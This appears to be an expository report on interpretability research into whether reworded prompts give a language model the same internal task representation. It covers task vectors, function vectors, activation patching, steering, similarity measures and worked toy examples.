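# Whether paraphrased instructions converge on the same internal task representation in language models

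## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. These models tend to answer the same request differently when it is worded differently, which is called prompt sensitivity. Researchers have mostly measured it by counting right answers. Newer work compares the numbers a model computes internally under each wording. The question is whether two wordings that ask for the same task also produce the same internal encoding of it.

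Finding antonyms is a convenient test task because it is short and the answers are easy to check. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) used different prompts to ask Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, for antonyms of the same set of words. Some prompts gave an instruction, such as "Give me the antonym of the following word" or "Given a word, provide its antithesis". Others gave only demonstrations, such as "narrow: wide; avoid: confront", from which the model had to infer the task. Accuracy differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. That range covers both kinds of prompt and varying numbers of demonstrations, so it does not measure the effect of rewording an instruction alone.

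### What the answers leave open

Suppose we ask a model for the opposite of "push" and it answers "drag". The answer is wrong but recognisably an attempt at an opposite, so the model has performed the right task badly. If it answers "shove" and goes on to give synonyms for the whole list, it has performed a different task, which is a task shift. A single answer is often consistent with both explanations. "Button" might be a failed attempt at an opposite, or the model might be continuing a familiar phrase. An accuracy score counts all three answers as the same error, though the remedies probably differ. A clearer instruction might fix a task shift but would do little for a model that doesn't understand the word.

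Correct answers are no more reliable as evidence. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates (fixed wordings with slots for the input) for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another. Some templates described the task properly, some were misleading, such as one asking whether the text was sports news, and some were irrelevant, such as a remark about how long to boil bonito flakes. Given a handful of labelled examples to learn from, models of 235 million to 175 billion parameters did practically as well with irrelevant templates as with proper ones.

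In their most striking result, T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on hundreds of written prompts, was given no examples and scored 78% with a template for checking whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. Every text in the set was grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would have scored only 52.7%. T0++ was apparently doing inference even though the instruction was to check grammar. This is a task shift by the definition above, and in this case it raised the score.

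Webson and Pavlick did not claim that accuracy settles what a model understands, since a person can understand an instruction perfectly and still lack the competence to follow it or choose not to comply. They could rule out one simple form of non-compliance, ignoring the prompt text entirely, because models did much worse on templates with no text. T0++ also did better on average with proper instructions than with any other category. These models are old and weak by current standards, and their scores are no guide to present systems. But it is still difficult to infer from a score what task a model is doing, which is the main reason to look at internal states.

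### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. At first, this vector does not reflect the surrounding words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "bank", whose initial vector is the same whether the text is about loans or rivers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gaperon, the Llama-style model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

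Layers work by addition. Each one reads the running vector at a token position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the update in full; stripped of its indices it is

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

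Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains many attention heads, and each head adds a weighted mixture of the current and earlier tokens' vectors to the current token's vector. For example, the vector for "bank" can take in information from "mud" and "fish" nearby and come to represent a riverbank. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 such heads. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Because the heads and feed-forward blocks all add their outputs to the vector, Ferrando and colleagues can write the score of each candidate next token as a sum, with one term for every head, one for every feed-forward block and one for the starting vector, so it makes sense to ask which heads contributed to an answer.

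The state at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from that state. Researchers who want one vector to represent a whole prompt therefore tend to use the residual stream at the final token. This vector can miss part of the task representation, which is any internal state that carries information about which task to perform, apart from the answer itself. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that for some tasks, including ones that require tracking a changing state, models formed no overall task representation at particular token positions. Two prompts might therefore carry the same task information but spread it differently over their tokens.

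The usual measure of likeness between two states is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of exactly 1, although the second is twice as long, because cosine does not depend on length.

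Some studies report distances instead of cosines. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, note that the two measures are equivalent when both vectors have length one, with distance √(2 − 2 cos θ). A cosine of 0.96 then corresponds to a distance of about 0.28. Without that rescaling the measures can differ, since doubling both vectors doubles the distance but leaves the cosine unchanged. Whether a cosine counts as high depends on how it compares with the cosines between different tasks. A value of 0.96 between two wordings of the antonym task means little if a request for synonyms scores 0.95 against either of them.

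*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) shows what internal states can add to a score. When a prompt lists "apple" ten times and asks how often it appears, Llama-3.2-1B always answers 8. Yet linear probes, simple regressions that predict a quantity from the residual stream, recovered the correct count almost perfectly from the first layer after the embedding onward. The 8 appeared late, when the feed-forward block of layer 14 added it, and switching that block off changed the wrong output. The model seems to have attempted the right task but done it badly, since it encoded the correct count internally and answered with a number.

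There are two reasons to be careful with it. The count rises with the length of the list in these prompts, so the probes may have been detecting length rather than the count. The leading candidate just before layer 14 was 12, which is also wrong, so the model was not about to output the correct count before the block changed the prediction.

### Three senses of "the same representation"

A claim that two wordings share a representation can mean that their states point in the same direction, which cosine similarity measures. It can also mean that the model uses the same components for both, such as the same attention heads. Or it can mean that the states are interchangeable, so that replacing a state in one run with the corresponding state from the other does not change the output. Researchers call this replacement activation patching.

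Two internal states can differ even when they lead the model to perform the same task. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and the later layers use only the first. The model gives opposites if that number is 1 and synonyms if it is −1. The second number records how formal the wording is.

- The states (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine of 0.98. Swapping them nevertheless turns a request for opposites into a request for synonyms.
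- The states (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Swapping them makes no difference to the answer.

Whether two runs use the same components is a separate question from whether they represent the same task. One head might write the 1 in one run and the −1 in another, so the tasks would differ even though the component is the same. Two different heads might also each write a 1, and the task would then be the same.

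Real models show similar gaps. Yang and colleagues found a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose output translates into words for cities when the task is naming capitals, and into words for companies when the task is naming a product's maker. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared different models rather than different wordings. They found information that could be read across models with 66% accuracy, but intervening on it flipped only 1.5% to 5.5% of predictions.

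Ferrando and colleagues give the opposite case, a toy network with two linear layers. Rotating the first layer's outputs and building the reverse rotation into the second layer leaves the network's output unchanged, although the intermediate states now point in different directions. This relies on the layers being linear, and it too compares two networks, but it is still true beyond this example that a direction matters only through what later layers do with it.

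Interchangeability is the most demanding of the three and the closest to what "same task" ought to mean, because it concerns how the model uses a state. Swapping the states of two paraphrases can leave the output unchanged just because nothing downstream uses them, so a convincing experiment also needs a control showing that a state from a different task changes the answer.

### Which prompts a study compares

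The literature often runs together four comparisons that differ a good deal in how much they change.

| Comparison | Example with antonyms | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase against paraphrase | "Give me the antonym of the following word" and "What word is the opposite of the word in the question?" | The words of the instruction |
| Template against template | "The antonym of push is" and the same request as a question with a space for the answer | The wording, the place of the input and often the last token |
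| Format against format | A free answer and a choice among four listed words | The form of the prompt and of the expected answer |
| Instruction against demonstrations | "Give me the antonym of the following word" and "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; push:" | Whether the prompt states the task or the model must infer it |

Only a comparison of paraphrases, rewordings that a competent reader would take to ask for the same task, tests the question directly. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) includes such a test. It fits a transformation that maps a model's states under one question about a story (what is its topic?) to its states under another (what emotion does it express?), then replaces the emotion question with three rewordings. In most layers, the fitted transformation stayed largely the same across the rewordings, both in Llama3-8B-Instruct and in a parallel test on a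 model that takes images. However, three rewordings of one question per model is a small sample. Liu and Chu use a language model to make paraphrases by replacing a set number of words with equivalents, which keeps the comparison controlled but leaves the sentence structure mostly unchanged.

Templates are only sometimes paraphrases of each other, so whether a result about templates applies to paraphrases depends on their wording. In the antonym set of Yang and colleagues, one template ends on the word "is" and the others end on a marker that signals an answer should follow, so the final-token states may differ for reasons unrelated to the task. Their templates for naming an athlete's sport differ even more, since one is an open question about what the athlete plays and another lists five sports to choose from, which changes the format.

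The form of a prompt can matter more than its meaning. When Webson and Pavlick kept the template but reversed the answer words, so that "no" stood for entailment and "yes" for its absence, one model's median accuracy after 32 examples fell by 22.2 percentage points, far more than the difference between categories of template. If a model's states differ between an open question and a multiple-choice one, the cause may be the kind of answer it has to give next, and it may encode the task the same way in both. *TokDrift* (2025) also studies a change of form. It uses cosine similarity to compare states before and after rewrites of program code that change how the code splits into tokens but leave the wording of instructions unchanged.

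An instruction and a list of demonstrations differ more than two paraphrases do. If a model forms the same task representation from the instruction and the demonstrations, it would probably also form the same one from two similar sentences. If the representations differ, the reason could be entirely that the model has to infer the task from the demonstrations, so the result wouldn't show whether paraphrases converge.

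## How a task representation is extracted and tested

In 2023, two groups independently published methods for extracting a task representation from a language model as a vector, and much later work uses one or both methods. Both groups extracted their vectors from prompts that demonstrated a task with examples, which a model can learn from without further training (in-context learning). They then inserted the vectors into prompts without useful examples and checked whether the model still performed the task. Later researchers have extracted vectors from written instructions, but these two groups did not, so neither compared paraphrases.

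### Copying a state from one run to another

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the right reply is "Yellow". Their hypothesis was that the model works in two stages. The earlier layers compress the demonstrations into a single vector θ at the last arrow, and the later layers apply the rule in θ to the query, "Corn". In symbols,

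T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

where S is the set of demonstrations, x is the query and T is the whole model. A stands for the computation that produces θ, and f for the one that applies it.

An ordinary run can't test this. The state at the last arrow may already contain information about "Corn", and the later layers can look back at the demonstrations instead of using θ. The experiment removes each of these possibilities:

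1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and record the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This state cannot depend on "Corn".
2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, so that there are no demonstrations to look back at.
3. At layer L of the second run, replace the state at the arrow with the recorded one, and let the remaining layers finish.

The third step is activation patching. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer L by trying different layers on a development set, and a similar intermediate layer worked best in all three LLaMA models they tested.

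The experiment covered 18 tasks with one-token answers, such as changing a letter's case, translating a word or naming a capital. The seven models ranged from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Patched runs kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models achieved with demonstrations, while accuracy with neither demonstrations nor a patch was 10–20%. For antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 19% with neither, 74% with the patch and 80% with demonstrations.

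Some tasks did much worse than the average. Pythia 2.8B translated from English to Spanish with 76% accuracy from demonstrations and 26% from the patch. Other scores were high but are weak evidence that the patch works, because the model did almost as well without it. For example, LLaMA 30B picked the first item of a list 98% of the time with the patch and 96% of the time without it. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if it brings accuracy close to the level with demonstrations and above the level without them.

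Hendel and colleagues also checked how much the vector depends on the choice of demonstrations. They made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, varying the demonstrations and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks. This shows some convergence across different examples, but the test did not vary the template.

### Finding the heads that carry the task

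Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from a similar observation. They averaged the last-token states at layer 12 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, over a set of antonym prompts. When they added this average to the state in a prompt that contained only a new word, GPT-J gave the antonym 24.3% of the time. Adding a vector to the residual stream in this way is called steering, and it shifts the existing state instead of replacing it as patching does.

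The average state includes everything the earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, and much of that presumably has nothing to do with the task. Todd and colleagues wanted to isolate the part that does. They examined only attention heads, because the task information has to get from the demonstrations to the last token. Their procedure for GPT-J was as follows:

1. Take 100 prompts for a task, each with ten correct demonstrations, and average each head's output at the last token. Use only prompts that the model answers correctly.
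2. Make a second set of prompts in which the answers are shuffled among the demonstrations, as in "narrow: confront; avoid: wide; push:". No rule now connects the words to their answers.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace the output of one head with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer changes. This change is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE):

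   CIE = P(right answer, with the patch) − P(right answer, without it)

4. Average the CIE over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks to get the head's average indirect effect, and rank all the heads by it.
5. Take the top ten heads and add up their average outputs for one task. The sum is the function vector (FV) for that task.
6. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

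Here is an example of steps 3 and 4 for a single head, with two tasks and two prompts per task. All the numbers are invented.

| Shuffled prompt | P(right answer) without the patch | P(right answer) with the patch | CIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, first prompt | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Antonyms, second prompt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Capitals, first prompt | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Capitals, second prompt | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

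The head's mean effect is 0.20 for antonyms and 0.04 for capitals, so its average indirect effect is 0.12. Suppose we keep the two heads with the highest averages, and this is one of them. If their average outputs on antonym prompts are (2, 1) and (1, −3), the antonym function vector is the sum, (3, −2). Adding it to a state of (4, 5) gives (7, 3). The capitals vector is the sum of the same two heads' average outputs on capitals prompts, so it differs from the antonym vector.

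The effects in real models were smaller. The largest average indirect effect of any head was about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so no single head had a large effect on its own. Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, since accuracy levelled off at around that number for most tasks, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. *Steering off Course* (2025) reports signs that other models and tasks respond differently to the number of heads, and it searches over both that number and the strength of the added vector.

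An antonym prompt with shuffled answers keeps the original layout and the same set of possible answers, so a head that carries only the layout should have little measurable effect. The ranking should therefore favour heads that carry the relation between word and answer.

### What function vectors could do

The main test covered six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising a word, naming capital cities, translating English to French, forming past tenses and forming plurals. The table gives average accuracy with and without the function vector.

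| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | The same, with FV | No demonstrations | The same, with FV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These percentages count only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten good demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Results without this filter were similar. In GPT-J, adding the averaged residual-stream state at the same layer gave 79.5% with shuffled demonstrations but only 9.5% with none, so selecting heads mattered most when the prompt had no demonstrations. Function vectors also did better with shuffled demonstrations than with none, probably because even wrong examples show the model the layout and the kind of answer to give, which the vector supplies only in part.

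On 34 further tasks, the vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B without demonstrations. Some had almost no effect in GPT-J, including those for synonyms, review sentiment and an athlete's sport.

Todd and colleagues then tested the vectors in 20 other prompt templates. They had extracted the vectors from a template that labels each word "Q" and each answer "A", while the new templates used labels such as "Input" and "Output" or "x" and "f(x)". With the vectors, GPT-J's average accuracy without demonstrations rose from 6.2% to 40.0%, though results varied widely (standard deviation 16.7 points). The templates differ in labels and punctuation, and none of them describes the task, so the result shows some tolerance of layout changes but provides little evidence about reworded instructions.

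The antonym vector's effect is more striking in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it. When the sentence ended with "can be understood as a synonym for", the vector raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%. With "injure" in that sentence, GPT-J continued with "heal", so the vector changed the task even though the wording calls for a synonym.

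Success still depended on the sentence. The plural vector worked 81.1% of the time after a passage about looking up a word in a dictionary, but only 36.0% after "When I think of x, I usually". The French vector worked 45.6% and 19.0% of the time, respectively. A vector that fails under a new wording may therefore still encode the right task, because the wording may make another continuation more likely.

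When a function vector is added to a model, some later part of the model has to work out the answer, because the vector does not contain it. Todd and colleagues illustrate this with antonyms. Suppose that adding a fixed vector v to the vector for any word gave the vector for its opposite. Then big + v = small and small + v = big, so 2v = 0, and v would have no effect. Addition alone therefore cannot produce antonyms. The need for later computation also fits their finding that function vectors had almost no effect when added in late layers, where little computation remains.

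*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) builds its vectors from a difference of average states instead of from attention heads. It found that steering worked better on tasks the model could already do. Accuracy with steering and accuracy without it had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 across six models. Steering seems to redirect abilities the model already has, so a vector can also fail because the model is bad at the task.

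### How the two methods compare with later ones

Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, ran both methods again on the 18 tasks from Hendel and colleagues, using five models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies:

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The query alone | 12.5% |
| A function vector | 48.2% |
| One demonstration | 64.3% |
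| A patched state, as in Hendel and colleagues | 75.8% |
| Five demonstrations | 86.8% |
| Fifteen demonstrations | 90.8% |
| Two trained vectors | 91.5% |

Both original methods clearly outperformed giving the model the query alone, which confirms the basic finding. But on average, a function vector helped less than a single demonstration, and a patched state helped about as much as between one and five demonstrations. Better choices of heads and strength might improve the function vector result. Even so, neither vector comes close to capturing everything a model gets from a good set of examples.

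The last row shows the method Ding and colleagues propose. They freeze the model and train two vectors per task on up to 256 queries with known answers. Before the first layer, they add one vector to the final prompt token and the tokens that introduce the answer, and the other to the rest of the query's text. With no demonstrations in the prompt, this performs slightly better than prompting with fifteen.

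These trained vectors replace demonstrations very well, but they are weaker evidence about how models represent tasks, because the model may never form anything like them by itself. Good performance alone therefore can't establish that a vector is the model's own task representation. The 2023 vectors are more likely to be the model's own, despite their lower scores, because they come from states the model computed while performing the task.

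### Whether the model relies on the vector

If inserting a vector makes a model perform a task, the vector is sufficient to trigger the task in that setting, but the model may not rely on it in an ordinary run, where the demonstrations are also available. To test whether it does, researchers have to interfere with an ordinary run.

Hendel and colleagues tested whether the model relies on a task vector by leaving demonstrations of one task in the prompt and patching in the vector for another. When the demonstrations showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalizing letters, the model produced capitals 77% of the time. When the demonstrations showed the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, it produced "-ing" forms 95% of the time. From the patched layer on, the model was mostly following the state at the arrow, even though it could still attend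 to the demonstrations. I think this is fairly good evidence of reliance, but it covers only three pairs of simple tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested which heads models rely on by disabling heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the heads that produce function vectors with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally. Yin and Steinhardt ranked the heads on one set of tasks, then replaced the top heads' outputs on 19 other tasks with their averages across all tasks, so that the outputs no longer varied with the task.

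Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, and the gap grew with model size. The two groups partly overlap in behaviour, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test without disabling heads that also ranked near the top on the other group's measure. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had about the same effect.

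Models therefore need these heads to learn from demonstrations. They may not need the function vector itself, because fixing a head's output at an average also removes any information the head carried about the particular query. The experiment also doesn't show whether the same heads matter when the prompt states the task in words.

The vector is also probably not the only encoding of the task. Todd and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on a compound task, translating the last word of a list into French. The model scored 84% with ten demonstrations and 13% with the function vector, so the vector missed most of what the model must encode to do the task. The rest could lie in other heads or at other token positions, which would fit the earlier finding that models form no overall representation of some tasks at particular tokens.

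How models form these vectors is also unclear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that Hendel and colleagues' vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If that is right, an instruction would have to produce its vector in some other way, because it has no examples to combine.

Two paraphrases could therefore yield different vectors that both work. Something similar happens with vectors used to steer a model's general behaviour. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types had the desired effect on average and none was clearly best, but the vectors often pointed in different directions. Their effects also varied widely between samples and were often the opposite of what was intended. *Understanding Unreliability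 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports, from earlier work, that such vectors often generalise poorly to slightly reworded prompts. A vector that works under the wording it came from is thus weak evidence that paraphrases share a representation.

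## How similar the internal states are across wordings and formats

A more direct test is to record a model's internal states under two wordings and measure how similar they are. Cosine similarity is the simplest measure, but a single value can be far too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the task. Researchers deal with this by subtracting what the states for all the prompts have in common, or by comparing many prompts at once.

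### How a cosine can mislead

Suppose every prompt ends with the same marker, which adds a large component to the final state, while the task adds only a small one. The state for antonyms might be (10, 1, 0) and the state for plurals (10, 0, 1). Their dot product is 100 and each has length √101, so their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the task components, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal.

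The usual way to remove the component that all the states share is centring, which subtracts the average state over all the tasks from each state. If two tasks have the states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), the average is (10, 0.5, 0.5), and centring leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1. Centring forces the resulting vectors to add up to zero, so some of them must point away from each other. A negative cosine after centring therefore doesn't show that the model treats two tasks as opposites.

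Wording can also lower the cosine between two states that share a task component. Suppose two paraphrases produce states with the same task component of length 1, and each state also has a component of length 3 that reflects its own wording. If these components are all at right angles, we can write the states as (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 1/10 = 0.1. A later layer that uses only the first coordinate still receives the same input from both.

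Centring does not fix this, because the wording components differ from prompt to prompt. Averaging over many prompts for the same task shrinks them, but the result describes the average prompt and is less useful for comparing any two wordings.

### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, uses the ranking of many similarities instead of the size of one. For example, four prompts that ask for antonyms or plurals, either as an open question or as multiple choice, form six pairs. For each of two attention heads, the table gives invented cosines between the head's outputs on the two prompts in each pair.

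| Pair of prompts | Same task? | Same format? | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms open, antonyms multiple-choice | yes | no | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Plurals open, plurals multiple-choice | yes | no | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Antonyms open, plurals open | no | yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonyms multiple-choice, plurals multiple-choice | no | yes | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Antonyms open, plurals multiple-choice | no | no | 0.20 | 0.05 |
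| Antonyms multiple-choice, plurals open | no | no | 0.25 | 0.02 |

To score a head for task, we assign 1 to each pair that shares a task and 0 to every other pair, then compute the rank correlation between these numbers and the cosines. We score it for format in the same way. Head A scores 0.83 for task, the highest value possible with these six pairs, and 0 for format. Head B scores 0 for task and 0.83 for format.

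Head B may still carry some information about the task. Among pairs that differ in format, those that share a task have cosines of 0.10 and 0.08, compared with 0.05 and 0.02 for those that share nothing. The task score is zero because the differences between formats are much larger.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of states. Suppose we run a hundred stories through a model with one question and then with a reworded version. For each question, we centre the hundred states by subtracting their average, then make a table of how similar each story's state is to every other story's. CKA measures how well the two tables agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating all the states from one question together, or doubling their length, leaves the score unchanged.

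Two wordings can therefore have a CKA of 1 even when their states point in different directions. Two different tasks can also have a CKA of 1 if changing the task moves every story's state by the same vector, because centring removes that shift. This is a serious limitation because function vectors change the task by adding a fixed vector. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, a fixed shift also accounted for the largest share of the explained change in states between two questions. RSA avoids this problem when prompts for different tasks appear in the same table, as they do above.

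### The same task in different formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, used RSA to test whether models represent a task the same way across formats. They chose seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, translations, past tenses, plurals, categories (apple → fruit) and effects (rain → wet). Each concept came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations, 1,050 in total, through Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B).

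All the prompts conveyed the task through demonstrations, and none stated it in words. The study therefore compares formats, not paraphrases.

Opiełka and colleagues built function vectors much as Todd and colleagues did, except that they ranked attention heads by their causal effect over all three formats instead of one. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same question type (open-ended or multiple-choice) had a mean cosine of 0.90, even though the prompts covered seven concepts. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. A cosine of 0.90 between two paraphrases would therefore be little evidence here that the model represents them as the same task.

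Function vectors may group by format because open-ended prompts are answered with a word and multiple-choice prompts with a letter. Opiełka and colleagues tested this by making the model answer multiple-choice questions with the word instead of the letter. The function vectors still grouped by format, so the difference between letters and words was not the cause. However, the model still had to pick its answer from a list, which is a different operation from producing an answer without options.

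To check whether heads specific to multiple choice were hiding what the other heads share across formats, Opiełka and colleagues separately analysed the three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that ranked in the top ten for every format. The outputs of these three heads were still nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same concept, although they grouped by concept within the multiple-choice prompts. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector encodes something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than simply "antonym".

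They then looked for attention heads that encode the concept in the same way across formats. They scored every head for concept using representational similarity analysis (RSA), then summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get a concept vector. These vectors grouped by concept across formats, but some format information remained. Vectors from the same question type had a mean cosine similarity of 0.55.

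The heads were chosen by this grouping, so the grouping itself is expected. The result also shows that such heads exist and that they are mostly not the ones that make up function vectors. In all four models, the two rankings shared none of their top five heads and between zero and four of their top 20. The separation is weaker further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 heads were in the top 100 on both rankings, while two random sets of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about ten. Both kinds of head were in similar layers.

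### Steering with the two kinds of vector

To test how each vector affects the output, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts, separate from the ones the vectors came from. Each prompt gave three demonstrations of one task, such as antonyms, then two of English-to-French translation, then a new word. The models tended to translate the word, and the researchers tried to steer them back to the earlier task with the vectors.

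For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which next tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points, when Opiełka and colleagues added an antonym vector.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
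| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for sweet, and answers in the multiple-choice prompts start with a bracket. In both cases, the function vector carried features of its original format into the new prompt. The concept vector favoured "sweet" every time.

The example is clear, and Opiełka and colleagues had tuned the steering strength and the number of heads on antonym prompts. The pattern across concepts and models was similar but less consistent. Function vectors usually had a larger effect than concept vectors when the formats matched, but they often lost this advantage when the formats differed, especially when they were extracted from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the source format.

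In the larger models, function vectors from French prompts also raised the probability of a French translation, and vectors from Spanish prompts raised it almost as much. Since the ambiguous prompts contained no Spanish, the vectors seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language.

The effect of a concept vector can depend on the language of the prompt. In a further test, the demonstrations gave Spanish antonyms followed by Spanish-to-English translations. A concept vector from English antonym prompts then steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector seems to strengthen the antonym task, while the prompt determines the language.

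However, concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no demonstrations. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, but unlike function vectors, they do not seem able to start one. Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations without testing them. The concept-vector heads may detect the task while the function-vector heads carry it out, or the concept-vector heads may form a backup mechanism that models do not normally need.

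They also note that they searched for heads that encode all seven concepts at once, so they could easily have missed a head that encodes only antonyms consistently across formats.

### Written questions and their paraphrases

The paraphrase test in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* is closer to this report's question because its prompts state the task in words. Half of the test used Llama3-8B-Instruct and 1,920 short stories. The researchers paired each story with a question about topic, a question about emotion and three rewordings of the emotion question, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt.

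The maps they fitted between these states apply the same rule to every story. There were five kinds, in order of flexibility:

1. Add a fixed vector.
2. Rotate or reflect the states and rescale them all equally, as well as shifting them.
3. Rescale each axis separately after the rotation.
4. Mix the dimensions in any linear way, plus a shift.
5. Apply a small neural network.

To test a paraphrase, the researchers fitted the map using the reworded emotion question. They then applied it to new stories and measured how much closer it brought the topic states to the states under the original emotion question. If the squared distance between the topic and emotion states was 100 before mapping and 20 after, the score would be (100 − 20)/100 = 0.8. If a rewording produced different states, the score would be lower because the map would move the topic states toward those instead of the original emotion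 states.

In Llama3-8B-Instruct, maps fitted to the rewordings scored close to maps fitted to the original question in all but the earliest layers. In the other half of the test, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that takes images, was asked about the scene and artistic style of pictures, and the scores were close mainly in the deeper layers. In both models, paraphrases had more similar effects in later layers, as we would expect if the early states mostly reflect the particular words.

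The final token is unlikely to explain the result in Llama3-8B-Instruct, because the researchers put each prompt into the model's chat template, so every prompt ended with the same marker whatever its wording. The evidence is limited, because the paper presents the paraphrase results as curves without exact figures. It also doesn't report how well a map fitted to an unrelated third question would score. That score would show how much of the match is specific to emotion.

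The same study suggests that the form of a question affects the states more than its subject does. In results pooled from three text models and three image models, the states differed more between "What emotion does this text express?" and "Does this text express joy?" than between the open question about topic and the open question about emotion. They differed least between two yes-or-no questions about different emotions.

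This resembles the result for function vectors, but with written questions instead of demonstrations. The comparison is imperfect because checking a story for joy is arguably a different task from naming its emotion.

### Convergence through the layers and during reasoning

Task information also became more prominent in the model's deeper layers in a study of visual puzzles. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*. In each one, a model sees three pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to new grids. Each puzzle combines a layout (the objects and their arrangement), a selector (which objects to change) and an action (what to do to them, such as recolouring or moving), so two puzzles can share an action but look different. The model learns the rule only from demonstrations, so the study compares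 related tasks across layouts rather than different wordings of one task.

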